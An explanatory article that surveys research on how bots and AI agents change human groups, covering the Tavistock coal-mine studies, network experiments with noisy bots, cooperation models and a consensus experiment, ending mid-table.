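# How AI agents affect human networks: position, visibility and the situations they create

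## Why the same AI system has different effects in different settings

An AI system's effects on people depend partly on what it does and partly on the setting. Such systems include chatbots, trading programs and AI agents, which choose and take actions with some independence and are now usually built on language models. They join people who already have colleagues, rivals, habits and rules. These existing arrangements affect the results of a system's actions, and the system's arrival can change them. Research on these effects examines outcomes for groups, such as whether people cooperate, whether a market stays stable and who drops out of a community. It grew partly out of studies of British coal mines around 1950 and now draws on sociology, network science, behavioural economics and several other fields.

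An invented example shows how much the setting can matter. A researcher has a microscope to herself for forty hours a week and needs it for five. Her AI assistant books ten hours in case an experiment fails, which harms nobody. In another laboratory, eight researchers share one microscope for forty hours a week, and each uses the same assistant with the same instructions. Each researcher needs five hours, so there is exactly enough time for everyone, but each assistant tries to book ten. The first four assistants fill the calendar, and the other four researchers get nothing. If no experiments fail that week, the microscope stands idle for twenty hours that those four researchers needed. An inspector who looked at only one assistant's bookings would find no fault, because the assistant made the same prudent reservation in both laboratories.

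### The five parts of a situation

A situation has five parts: who is present, what connects them, what each can do, what each knows, and what each stands to gain or lose. When an AI system changes outcomes by changing one of these parts, the result is a situation-level effect, which nobody can identify from the system's outputs alone.

An AI system can change who is in a group by joining it or by driving people out. In online auctions, some bidders use sniping programs, which place a bid in the last moments before closing. Inexperienced bidders who lose to such a program become less likely to enter another auction, according to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that mix people and autonomous programs. The review describes a similar loss on Zooniverse, where volunteers classify scientific images. Combining the judgements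 of volunteers and a machine was a better way to find candidate supernovae than using either alone, but it made it harder for the platform to keep its volunteers. With fewer volunteers, the machine could eventually perform worse.

Connections between people change too. Bots (simple programs that follow fixed rules) have prompted Twitter users to follow and talk to one another. An office assistant might reduce contact between coworkers if newcomers ask it the questions they used to ask a colleague.

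Moderators on the discussion site Reddit have widely adopted Automod, a program that enforces a community's rules automatically. It takes over menial tasks but, as Tsvetkova and colleagues point out, does not necessarily reduce the moderators' workload. They have to keep updating it as users change their language and behaviour, and answer the people it has wrongly banned.

Adding knowledge can do harm. For example, pricing algorithms that predict demand better can help a cartel survive. An AI system's effects also depend on what people do not know, above all whether they are dealing with a person or a program.

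Stakes are often the easiest part to see and to regulate. High-frequency trading programs make money by acting on pricing errors before anyone else can. One regulatory response is to process trades in batches at slower intervals, which reduces the reward for speed without changing the programs. The laboratory could similarly limit each person to five hours a week on the microscope, so that everyone gets their time without any improvement to the assistants' design.

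### The coal-mine studies

The practice of analysing people and technology together can be traced to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways to raise productivity in British industry without heavy spending. In coal mining, output had failed to rise in step with mechanisation. Men were leaving for the factories and disputes were frequent, even though conditions of employment had improved. Absenteeism among the men who stayed averaged 20 per cent. These details come from *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), a first-hand account by Eric Trist, one of the institute's founders.

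Before mechanisation, small groups of miners managed themselves and were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Mechanisation introduced "longwall" working, along a single extended coal face. Crews became large, each man had one task, and supervisors took over coordination. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, later returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and unexpectedly found that the men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, had revived the older practice at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped tasks and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were few and output was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual problems.

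That contrast was only suggestive, because the Haighmoor faces were short and the conventional ones long. The regional coal board also refused to let the research continue. By Trist's account, it feared the shift in power that self-governing groups would bring and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in print, so Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper dealt only with conventional longwall working. The board maintained that self-governing groups could never work on a longwall.

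*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall units in the Durham coalfield. They worked the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional unit, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men formed one group, rotated through the tasks and shifts, and shared their pay equally. The researchers called this arrangement composite, and found miners already using it.

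| Measure | Fourteen task groups | One shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Absence (share of possible shifts) | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Work cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before losing a scheduled cut of coal | 12 | 65 |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Part of the gap in tonnage arose because the composite face had thicker coal and a better haulage system. The last row adjusts for both, so it is the fairer comparison.

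The fourteen groups spent about a quarter of all working time at the face on tasks that one group had created for another. The work ran in a cycle over three shifts, and each group took over the face as the previous one had left it. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, who measured their work in tons, set the roof supports with little regard for the pullers, who had to move the equipment forward on the next shift. The pullers left old supports lying in the cuttermen's track. Management paid for this extra work, so nobody had a reason to stop causing it. On the composite face, such work took up less than 1 per cent of the time.

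Morale differed in the same way. On the conventional face, men trusted their own small group and were suspicious of the rest. When the roof broke or the stone was bad, the group whose task it affected had to bear the strain without relief, while men in the composite crew could rotate to other tasks. First-line supervisors on the conventional face spent their days bargaining over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face.

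Machinery cannot explain these differences, because both faces had the same machinery. The cause is harder to isolate, because pay rules differed along with the grouping of tasks, and the comparison covers only one pair of faces. Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. They also compared two adjacent composite faces with the same technology and the same equal sharing of pay. Men on one face tended to stick to a single task and workplace, while men on the other moved about freely. The freer crew consistently extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal. When conditions worsened, single-day absences doubled on the more rigid face and barely changed on the freer one. Organisation therefore made a difference even under the same pay arrangements, though a much smaller one, and pay may well account for a good part of the original gap.

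A case from the East Midlands supports the same conclusion. Self-governing crews there had achieved high output with new machines. Then the union negotiated special pay for the machine operators, and bonuses for other classes of worker followed. The crews broke up, and Trist records that the conventional system returned within a year or two.

Trist took the concept of the sociotechnical system from the Haighmoor, and the later studies developed it. In this concept, people, technology and rules of work form one system whose parts shape each other, and output and job satisfaction depend on how well the parts fit. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, count the 1951 paper among the foundations of present research on people and AI. Unlike coal-cutting machines, AI systems take part directly in communication and coordination. They can answer people,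 bargain with them and pass for human, which creates kinds of effects that the Tavistock researchers had no occasion to study.

### Three orders of effect

Tsvetkova and colleagues sort these effects into three orders by whose behaviour differs from what it would be in a group with only humans.

First-order effects arise because machines behave differently from people. They occur even when people don't know machines are present and don't change their own behavior. For example, covert bots on Twitter produce more content than human users but take less part in replies and mentions, which is enough to change the mix of material on the platform.

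Second-order effects arise when machines interact with people and with one another. People cooperate less with a partner they know is a bot than they would with a person. The well-known case of machines interacting with each other is Wikipedia, where maintenance bots have repeatedly undone each other's edits over long periods. Most of these reverts are routine upkeep or reflect disagreements between the bots' human owners.

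Third-order effects are changes in how people treat each other. In experiments with small teams, a robot that expressed vulnerability made its human teammates more willing to admit mistakes, console one another and laugh together. The researchers compared one kind of robot with another, so the result does not show that a team does better with a robot than without one. People may also treat each other differently merely because they suspect a machine is present, even if it does nothing.

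The three orders of effect require different evidence. Testing the system alone can show only how the machine behaves, which is what first-order effects arise from. Studying one person with one machine can show how people respond to it. Observing a third-order effect requires at least two people and a machine, and preferably a comparison group without a machine. This is the basic reason to evaluate AI systems in several layers.

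Effects of different orders can also counteract each other. In one experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe, bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage once the partners learned they were bots. Adding the separate effects of an effective bot and cooperative people would have led to the wrong prediction.

The scheme is limited as a summary of evidence because its proposers chose examples to illustrate it and did not search the literature systematically. Most of the machines they reviewed were simple, and few used sophisticated machine learning. Tsvetkova's later essay, *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, extends the same concerns to chatbots and AI agents. She asks how machines behave, how people treat them compared with other people, how machines interact, and how they affect the groups they join. Her examples for the last question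 include both benefits and drawbacks. Trading algorithms make markets more efficient but also more volatile, and office assistants raise productivity in some respects while creating new work in others. The essay is a research agenda, and experiments have yet to settle whether findings about simple bots hold for agents built on language models.

### Games and networks

This subject spans several fields. Human-computer interaction studies how individuals use and perceive a system, organisational research studies coordination at work, and sociology studies norms and relations across whole groups. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that none of these disciplines fully explains behaviour in systems of people and machines. Physicists are also interested in the subject. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing behavioural models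 cannot by themselves capture societies in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. "Situation-level" is a descriptive label, not an established term in any of these fields. The fields share a few concepts, mostly from game theory and network science.

In game theory, a game is a model of a choice in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. In a coordination game, people do best when their choices fit together. For example, if two researchers must use the same calendar to avoid clashes, each might score 2 points if their calendars match and 0 if they don't. Neither has any reason to let the other down. The difficulty is reaching a match, or leaving a poor one that everyone has already settled on.

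A social dilemma is a situation in which the choice that is best for each person leaves the group worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the shared microscope can illustrate. Researchers A and B each choose whether to book only the hours they need or to book extra. The invented scores below list A's result first and B's second.

| | B books what B needs | B books extra |
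|---|---|---|
| **A books what A needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A books extra** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 points by booking extra and 3 by holding back. If B books extra, A gets 1 point by booking extra and 0 by holding back. Booking extra is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both book extra and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if a player does best by exploiting a cooperative partner, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst when exploited.

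The table also shows what the booking assistant changed. Suppose booking extra used to require emails and written justifications, an effort worth 3 points. Subtracting 3 from each of A's scores for booking extra leaves 2 if B holds back and −2 if B books extra. Holding back gives A 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is the better choice whatever B does, and there is no dilemma. The same is true for any effort worth more than 2 points. An assistant that removes this effort restores the scores in the table and so creates the dilemma, even though neither researcher has become greedier.

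It matters which game people are in because a remedy for one may be useless in another. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that a bot that makes occasional random moves can dislodge a group from a poor solution to a coordination problem, but randomness doesn't remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Models of mixed populations also call for some caution because, as Han and colleagues observe, they typically treat artificial agents as independent of one another, when in practice many may belong to one company or serve one interest group. Eight booking assistants from the same supplier, for example, might behave more like a single player.

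Most games of this kind involve a handful of players, while in larger groups people deal with some members and never meet others. Network science represents each member of such a group as a node and each connection between two members as a tie. A node's degree is its number of ties, and a hub is a node with many more ties than most. Suppose that the eight researchers settle their bookings only through a laboratory manager. The network has nine nodes and eight ties. The manager is the hub, with a degree of 8, and each researcher has a degree of 1. If all nine people begin to consult one shared AI assistant, the network becomes hybrid, meaning that some members are people and some are artificial. The assistant enters with a degree of 9, the manager's degree rises to 9, and each researcher's rises to 2. The assistant is as well connected as the manager from its first day, and a mistake in its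 advice can reach everyone in the laboratory directly.

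## Where the agent sits in the network

A hub such as the laboratory's shared assistant can affect more people than a member at the edge of the network, but this reach does not guarantee a better result for the group. Experimenters can test the effect of position directly, because they can choose who is connected to whom and where to place the agents. Shirado and Christakis (2017) did this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, with groups of people who had to solve a puzzle together.

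### The colour game

Twenty players each chose green, orange or purple and could switch at any time. Two connected players with the same colour clashed, and the group succeeded once there were no clashes. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, so someone with no clash of her own couldn't tell where the remaining clashes were. Everyone earned $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time and fell to zero if the group hadn't finished within five minutes. This was a coordination game because nobody could gain by exploiting anyone else.

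The researchers built a new network for each group. They added members one at a time and tied each newcomer to two existing members, favoring those who already had many ties. This produces a few hubs and leaves most members with few ties. Every network could be solved, but some had only 6 solutions while others had thousands.

The experiment involved 4,000 people, recruited online, in 230 sessions. In 30 sessions all the players were human. In 180 others, three bots replaced three of the people, and the players were not told. The bots made a decision every 1.5 seconds, roughly human speed. Their basic rule was to switch to the colour least common among their neighbours, or to keep their colour if they already had it. Some bots always followed this rule, while others ignored it 10 or 30 per cent of the time and picked one of the three colours at random, which the researchers call noise. They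 put the bots on the three nodes with the most ties, on the three with the fewest, or on three chosen at random. Each of the nine combinations of noise level and position had 20 sessions.

The paper's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, lists the time for every session. For each combination, the table gives the number of groups out of 20 that finished and the median time, counting an unsolved game as 300 seconds.

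| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ties | 170.6 s (12) | 103.1 s (17) | 298.1 s (10) |
| Random | 300.0 s (9) | 269.1 s (11) | 297.3 s (10) |
| Fewest ties | 267.2 s (10) | 159.3 s (13) | 70.6 s (14) |

Of the 30 groups without bots, 20 finished, and their median time was 232.4 seconds. Placing bots with 10 per cent noise on the best-connected nodes cut the median by 55.6 per cent, to 103.1 seconds. This was the only one of the nine combinations that differed significantly from the groups without bots. If the bots had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 1.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.015).

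Groups with the noisiest bots on the least-connected nodes (the bottom right-hand cell) had an even lower median time of 70.6 seconds. Twelve of these groups finished within 90 seconds, compared with nine in the winning combination. But six never finished, and over the full five minutes the difference from the human groups was not significant. With 20 sessions in each cell, a median can vary a lot by chance.

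The evidence that central position matters on its own is also weaker than the paper suggests. The main text lists it among the factors with a significant effect, but in the supplement's model without interactions its p-value is 0.109. The evidence is better for the combination of a central position with 10 per cent noise, especially in networks with few solutions. But the researchers made nine comparisons, which raises the probability that at least one would appear significant by chance. They first checked that the groups differed overall (p = 0.024), but a stricter correction would require a p-value below about 0.0056 for any one combination. The headline result does not meet that threshold, although a version of the test that allows for the difficulty of each network just does (p = 0.005).

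For comparison, Shirado and Christakis worked out a solution in advance for the remaining 20 sessions and fixed the three best-connected nodes at the right colours for the whole game. Eighteen groups finished, with a median time of 133.1 seconds. This was not significantly different from the result for groups with slightly noisy bots, even though the bots saw only their neighbours' colours.

### Why a random move can help

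Four people in a line are enough to show how a group gets stuck. Suppose A is connected to B, B to C and C to D, and each chooses between two colours.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green | purple | purple | green | B–C |
| C switches at random | green | purple | green | green | C–D |
| D switches to end the clash | green | purple | green | purple | none |

The puzzle starts with one clash, and no single switch reduces the number of clashes. If A or D switches, there are two. If B or C switches, the clash moves to another tie. Players who only make moves that reduce clashes therefore get stuck, although a solution exists. If C switches anyway, D can then switch and solve the puzzle.

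The example shows why noise helps, but it does not by itself show why a central position does, because B and C are both in the middle of the line and the two people with the clash. A random switch by A, at the end of the line, can also work. There are then two clashes, and B can end both by turning green if B reacts before A switches back.

Groups in the experiment got stuck in the same way. In one session without bots, every player had found one of the least common colours among their neighbours by 105 seconds, but a clash still remained. The amount of noise a group can use depends on whether others have time to respond. A bot that decides every 1.5 seconds makes 200 decisions in five minutes, of which about 20 are random with 10 per cent noise and about 60 with 30 per cent. On the best-connected nodes, bots without noise reduced the number of clashes but prolonged those that no single player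 could resolve. Bots with 30 per cent noise shortened these deadlocks but caused more clashes overall. Only bots with 10 per cent noise reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the deadlocks.

People also played better with one another. The researchers estimated that people in groups without bots took about 4 per cent of their opportunities to choose a colour that added clashes rather than leave things alone. Slightly noisy bots at the centre made well-connected people more willing to make such moves and people at the edge less willing. Deadlocks became shorter even between people who had no tie to a bot. Bots without noise made people more rigid, and very noisy bots made even those at the edge erratic. Shirado and Christakis say the helpful bots served a teaching function. People may not have learned anything and may only have responded to the different colours around them, but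 either way the bots changed what happened between humans.

The players did not appreciate the help. They were less satisfied with their neighbours when some were noisier bots, and they preferred bots that never made a random move, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the wrong bot. In a further 20 sessions, telling people which neighbours were bots made no significant difference to solution times. However, the reported times were 153.4 seconds with labels and 103.1 without, so the labels may still have slowed players down.

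### Hubs and dispersed agents

The best-connected bots usually had six or more ties, while the average player had fewer than four. When a node with six ties switches colour, it changes the puzzle for six people, compared with two for a node with two ties. Any of these people may then find an improving move that passes the change further along.

A central agent's reach magnifies whatever it does, including its mistakes. The number and length of clashes varied with the amount of noise when the bots were at the centre, but hardly varied when they were at the edge. In the sessions without bots, groups did best when their three best-connected people made occasional wrong moves. This fits the same account, although it comes from only 30 games, and nobody controlled how these people behaved.

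In a social dilemma, it can be better to spread agents out. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), 24 players decided in each of ten rounds how much money to contribute to a common pool. The researchers increased the pool and divided it equally among neighbours, whatever each had given. Each player had five neighbours, so there were no hubs. The five networks ranged from four separate cliques, in which everyone was tied to everyone else, to a random arrangement. The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions.

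Suri and Watts then added artificial players that always gave the full amount or always gave nothing, placed so that nearly everyone had exactly one as a neighbour. People gave more next to a generous neighbour and less next to a stingy one, and were equally ready to do either. The benefit of a generous player reached only its direct neighbours.

If influence stops after one step, agents that share neighbours reach fewer people than agents that are spread out. For example, if 24 players, four of them agents, are arranged in four cliques of six, placing one agent in each clique gives all 20 people an agent as a neighbour, while placing all four in the same clique gives only two people one. Clustering may also do harm. Tsvetkova and colleagues explain that people tend to wait for someone else to cooperate before they do, but become more likely to exploit others once they see many cooperators.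 A second generous agent beside the same person could therefore undo some of the good done by the first.

Influence travelled further in the colour experiment because of the type of game. When one player switches to a neighbour's colour, that neighbour has a clear reason to switch too, which may give a third player a reason to switch. In a social dilemma, generosity creates no such pressure, because the person who receives the money can keep it.

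Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that cooperative bots work when they are well dispersed in networks where people have similar numbers of ties, and when they are central in networks where some people have far more ties than others. Simulations support the second part. In *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024) modelled a large population in which a few hubs held many of the ties. Ten agents had a strong effect on cooperation when placed on the best-connected nodes, but almost none when placed on random nodes. The effect was clearest in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates, but refusing is safer. The simulated people were set up to copy neighbours who earned more, including agents, so an agent on a hub necessarily had many potential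 imitators.

The right behaviour for an agent also depends on the game. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would also rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In one of the versions that Guo and colleagues analysed, both drivers score 1 if they both shovel and 0 if neither does. If only one shovels, that driver scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.2. If q is the share of possible partners who shovel, someone who shovels can expect to score 0.5 + 0.5q, and someone who refuses can expect 1.2q. Shovelling therefore scores higher only while q is below about 71 per cent. Agents that always shovel raise q towards that limit, above which people score higher by refusing. Agents that always refuse lower q, which makes shovelling worthwhile for people.

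That calculation assumes that anyone can meet anyone. When Guo and colleagues put many agents on the least-connected nodes of a network with hubs, agents that refused to cooperate again increased human cooperation more than agents that cooperated. The reverse was true on the best-connected nodes. A designer who knew the game but not the network could therefore choose the wrong agent.

### When placement or persistent cooperation fails

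Spreading cooperative bots well through a network is not enough to make them effective. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had groups of 16 people play a social dilemma game for 30 rounds. Without bots, the share who cooperated fell from 65.1 to 36.4 per cent. In other groups, each person was also connected to one bot, which either always cooperated or repeated that person's previous choice. Neither kind of bot materially changed the decline.

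The bots in this experiment were spread as evenly as possible, but each was tied to only one person, who had about five neighbours in total. The artificial players in Suri and Watts's study were also one neighbour in five, but they did raise their neighbours' contributions. The two games differed in length, in whether people could give part of their money and in whether ties could change, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Bots that helped people change their ties were more successful.

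Tsvetkova and colleagues describe another experiment in which cooperative bots slightly increased cooperation among their direct neighbours but did not significantly increase it across the network. Participants knew that some players were bots, but not which ones. According to the review, bots trained to behave like people adapted slowly in a game about forming groups, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

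In simulations, bots that always cooperate can even reduce cooperation. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, placed cooperative bots at random on a grid where each player had eight neighbours. Cooperators can survive on this grid without bots by forming compact clusters and supporting one another. When ordinary players closely copied whoever earned most, adding bots reduced cooperation in conditions where these clusters would otherwise have survived. A plausible reason is that the bots also cooperate with neighbouring defectors, which raises the defectors' earnings and leads other players to copy them.

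The harm disappeared, and the same bots increased cooperation, when Si and colleagues made a small change to the model. They gave each player a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed choice, drew an action from that probability and based the player's payoff on that action. Whether a bot helps or harms in these models thus depends on an assumption about human decisions that is hard to verify outside the models.

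The results from Guo and Si's models need to be checked with people, because human players do not always behave as simulations suggest. In a laboratory study, *Coordination on Networks* (2013), Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues had people play a stag hunt on a tightly clustered network and on a random one. Simulations had suggested that the clustered network would reach the better outcome more often, but with human players it did not. The simulations matched the laboratory results once the researchers programmed them with the rule that people had used. The economist Simon Gächter, commenting on the 2017 experiment, suggested using its approach to find the location and level of noise that work best under different networks and incentives.

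### One controlled car on a ring road

Traffic is a physical counterpart to these experiments. When cars are close together and one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards until cars stop, even though nothing is blocking the road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put more than 20 cars on a circular track and found that such waves arose repeatedly, and that controlling the speed of a single car could damp them. The controlled car can hold a steadier speed by letting the gap in front of it grow and shrink as the cars ahead speed up and slow down.

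Every car on a ring is equally central, since each follows one car and leads another. The controlled car has a wide effect because nobody can overtake it, so its steady driving spreads to each driver behind it in turn. It helped by reacting less than the other drivers, who were overreacting. The groups in the colour game had the opposite problem, since they were stuck and benefited from some disorder.

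This advantage is weaker on an ordinary highway, because drivers can change lanes and move into the gap the controlled car needs. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and other partners, tested 100 controlled cars in normal traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The team reported signs of lower fuel consumption among vehicles close behind the controlled cars. This is weaker evidence than the ring experiment's, because nobody can repeat the same morning's traffic without the controlled cars.

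### AI systems as hubs

The agents in these experiments followed simple rules, and most could not talk, explain themselves or learn. The experimenters also chose the agents' starting positions and, in most cases, kept the network fixed. An AI agent in a workplace may instead become a hub because people find it useful, or lose that position after a few bad answers. It can also give different answers to different people. These experiments therefore show that position can matter, but not how much it matters for the agents organisations are now adopting.

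*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) proposes that an AI hub would affect a network differently from a human hub in the same position. An AI system can answer more people at once and with less delay, so information crosses the network faster. Earlier research on human groups found that fast communication helps with easy problems, because a good answer spreads quickly. On hard problems, it can lead everyone to settle on a mediocre answer before anyone has found a better one. Hemmatian and colleagues predict that an AI hub would increase this risk unless its designers made its contributions more varied. A human hub would slow the group down but could notice anomalies and take responsibility for decisions.

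For example, if all eight researchers in the laboratory ask the assistant how to prepare a difficult sample, they may all be using the same method by lunchtime. If they have to wait for the manager, some will try their own methods first, and one of these may be better. The assistant saves everyone time if its method is the best available, but otherwise it may prevent the group from discovering that a better one exists.

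Hemmatian and colleagues label this a conjecture and make similar ones about other positions. An AI system that links two otherwise separate groups of people might spread information faster but distort it and make the groups more alike. A person who directs many AI agents might get more work done but become unable to check it all. The best related evidence they cite is that teams performed better when the members best at understanding what others think held the positions that connected the rest. This supports the idea that a hub's qualities matter, but it doesn't compare human hubs with artificial ones.

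The 2017 colour experiment includes such a comparison, since bots took places that people would otherwise have held. Groups with bots that always made the locally best move at their hubs did not differ significantly from human groups, and groups with slightly noisy bots did better. How the bots behaved therefore mattered more than whether a bot or a person held the position. The bots without noise also prolonged deadlocks, which resembles the premature agreement that Hemmatian and colleagues expect. But the bots acted at human speed and passed on only a colour, so the experiment could not test the effects of speed and capacity that the conjecture depends on.

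Hemmatian and colleagues propose a direct test that keeps the position fixed and changes only whether a person or an AI system occupies it. They would compare these groups with human-only and AI-only groups, and measure how quickly members agree, whether they make the same errors, and whether the final answer is correct. Their prediction is specifically about hard problems, so a test with only easy ones could make the AI hub look better than it is.

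## How many agents there are

Doubling the number of agents in a group does not always double their effect. Suppose six researchers share a microscope for forty hours a week and each needs five, which leaves ten hours spare. An assistant that books ten hours for its user takes five of the spare hours. Two such assistants use up the spare time without harming anyone, but a third leaves someone short. In other cases, a few agents help a group but more of the same agents undo the benefit.

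### A model of cooperation

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how cooperation depends on the share of agents in a network. Each node represents either a person, who can switch between cooperating and defecting, or an agent, which follows a fixed rule.

The people play a donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator bears a cost c to give a neighbour a larger benefit b. A defector gives nothing and keeps whatever others give. Two cooperators each earn b − c from their tie, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b.

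Fu and colleagues compare tit-for-tat agents with neutral ones. A tit-for-tat agent treats people as they treat it, so a cooperator earns b − c from a tie with it and a defector earns nothing. A neutral agent neither gives nor takes, so nobody earns anything from a tie with it.

From time to time, one person copies the strategy of a human neighbour, and she is more likely to copy neighbours who earn more in total. Very occasionally, she picks a strategy at random instead. Because random picks are so rare, nearly everyone usually uses the same strategy, and the population only occasionally switches between cooperation and defection. Long-run cooperation is the share of people who cooperate, averaged over a very long time. It would be 50 per cent if earnings did not affect copying, so cooperation counts as favoured when the share is higher than that.

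Without agents, the outcome depends on how many ties people have. If everyone has k ties, cooperation wins under this kind of copying when b/c is greater than k, an earlier result that *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* restates. When b/c is too low, adding agents can make up the difference. Fu and colleagues derive the share of agents that the network must exceed:

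| Type of agent | Minimum share of agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1) | 4.8% |
| Neutral | ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1)) | 16.7% |

If the result is negative, cooperation needs no agents. In the paper's simulations, everyone has four ties and the cost is 0.4 times the net benefit, b − c. If the net benefit is 1, then c is 0.4, b is 1.4 and c/b is about 0.286. The ratio b/c is 3.5, which is less than 4, so cooperation fails without agents. The numerator of both formulas is 4 × 0.286 − 1, or about 0.143. Dividing by 3 gives a minimum of 4.8 per cent for tit-for-tat agents, and dividing by 0.286 × 3 gives 16.7 per cent for neutral ones. In a network of 800 nodes, that is about 38 tit-for-tat agents or 133 neutral ones.

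Agents that do nothing can help by reducing the number of ties between people. Suppose a person has four neighbours and one of them, a human, is about to copy her. When 16.7 per cent of nodes are agents, each of the other three is human with probability 0.833, so she has 1 + 3 × 0.833 = 3.5 human neighbours on average, which equals b/c. The earlier rule therefore still holds if k counts only ties between people. Tit-for-tat agents reduce these ties in the same way and also reward cooperators, so fewer of them are needed.

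### Why cooperation peaks and then falls

Above the threshold, adding agents increases cooperation for a while and then reduces it. With the values in the example, the formula for long-run cooperation with neutral agents comes to

0.5 + 0.067 × A × (4 − 3p) × (2.4p − 0.4)

where p is the share of agents. The last bracket is negative until p reaches 16.7 per cent and then grows, because agents make cooperating more worthwhile compared with defecting. For tit-for-tat agents this bracket is 8.4p − 0.4, which turns positive earlier and grows faster. The bracket before it is the average number of human neighbours from the previous calculation, and it shrinks as agents replace people.

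A, which measures how much choice people have about whom to copy, also shrinks as the share of agents grows. It is an average, and a person with m human neighbours contributes 1 − 1/m to it, which is 0.75 for four neighbours, 0.5 for two and zero for one. People with a single human neighbour copy that neighbour however little the neighbour earns, so the higher earnings of cooperators don't affect whom they copy. A is 0.75 in a network without agents, 0.43 when half the nodes are agents and 0.16 when 80 per cent are.

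The formula gives these approximate levels of long-run cooperation:

| Share of agents | Neutral agents | Tit-for-tat agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 10% | 47% | 58% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 50% | 56% | 77% |
| 60% | 55% | 73% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

In the simulations too, cooperation was highest when agents made up between 40 and 50 per cent of the network, and it peaked at a lower share with tit-for-tat agents than with neutral ones. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that a moderate number of agents shields cooperators from defectors, while too many break up clusters of cooperators and block the paths along which cooperation spreads. A network with too many agents loses much of the benefit, and long-run cooperation drifts back towards the 50 per cent that chance alone would produce, but the network does no worse than one with no agents.

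These percentages depend on several assumptions, most importantly weak selection, which means that earnings have very little influence on copying. In the simulations, a neighbour who earned 4 points more than another was less than 1 per cent more likely to be copied, although 4 points is all that a cooperator can earn from four cooperative neighbours. Si and colleagues found that cooperative bots on a grid increased cooperation when imitation was weak, but could harm it when players closely followed whoever earned most. In the versions of their model where the bots did harm, cooperation among the other players was below 10 per cent even when half the population were bots, if the dilemma was too severe for cooperators to survive on their own. The two models differ in more than the strength of imitation, because in Si and colleagues' model players could copy the bots and the bots also cooperated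 with defectors.

Fu and colleagues also placed their agents at random in a network where everyone had the same number of ties, so the main result leaves out the effects of position. Their formula assumes many people, and it fitted the simulations less closely once agents outnumbered people. In extensions to the model, they used agents run by language models and placed some agents on hubs. They again found a minimum and a best share of agents, but the people were still simulated. An organisation therefore has no reason to treat 40 to 50 per cent as a target. The general pattern is more credible than the number, because Guo and colleagues also found that, in snowdrift and stag hunt games, a minority of agents could bring about full cooperation and adding more could disrupt it.

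### Agreeing on a description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in an experiment with real people. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs, and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. The two partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the sentences were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores.

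Players could call the figure a sitting rabbit or an arrangement of triangles, and both answers were equally good as long as the partners gave the same one. Like the colour game, this was a coordination game, but here players succeeded by matching. The human players came from Chinese universities and knew that AI agents might be taking part, but not how many. The agents all used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can interpret images.

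Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between the last-round sentences of every pair of members, human or agent.

| Agents | People | Agreement | Change from all-human group | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 52% |
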